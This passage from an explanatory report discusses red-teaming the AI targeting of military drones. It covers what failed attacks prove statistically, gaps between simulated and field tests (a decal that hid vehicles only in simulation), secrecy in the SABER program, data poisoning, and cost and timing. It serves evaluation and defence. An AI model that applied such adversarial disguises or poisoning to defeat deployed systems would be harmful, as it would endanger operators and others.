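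A red team's results also depend on its composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tested model's access to tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low. If three independent teams with the same resources all fail, the chance that another such team would succeed could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 failures in a row. A success is much stronger evidence. But a more skilled enemy with the same access would probably find the weakness sooner, so the measured time to defeat is better treated as a maximum than as a forecast.

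Simulations may suggest attacks that fail in reality and miss attacks that would work. Shrestha and colleagues' decal hid some vehicles in a simulated city but none of the toy vehicles at comparable heights. Testers can catch the first kind of error by searching for attacks in simulation and confirming them on a range. Missed attacks are harder to catch, because a search in a simulation that leaves out mud or engine heat will never suggest an attack that depends on them. The team therefore needs time on the range to try ideas that did badly in simulation or never came up there. Range space may be short, since DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has said that the United States should have more of it for open-air testing.

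An enemy who read a full report of the test would learn how to defeat the weapon. SABER limits this risk by requiring a Secret clearance for its experiments and reviewing papers before publication. A buyer could publish the time to defeat and the recovery time without describing the disguises, but an enemy could still use those numbers to choose which weapon to work on first. If the buyer publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether the team was any good. An independent reviewer with a clearance is a reasonable compromise, though the public would still have to trust that reviewer. Secrecy protects the weapon only for a while, because crews at the front will run their own experiments.

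The last objection is cost. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a SABER contract worth $3.9 million, which is about 0.35% of the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, or the price of roughly 700 of its drones. The contract pays for only part of one red team's work, so testing costs more than this comparison suggests. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, partly to imitate opponents who use AI and electronic warfare.

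Time may limit this testing more than money does. The hypothetical test above would take about 80 days if the developer used all 14 days for the last update, but Ukraine makes major changes to its long-range drones every four to six weeks. A buyer could run the full protocol once on a network that many drones share, then rerun the known attacks on each new version and bring in a new team every few months. Between those visits, the buyer would know whether old disguises still fail, but not how long it would take to find a new one.
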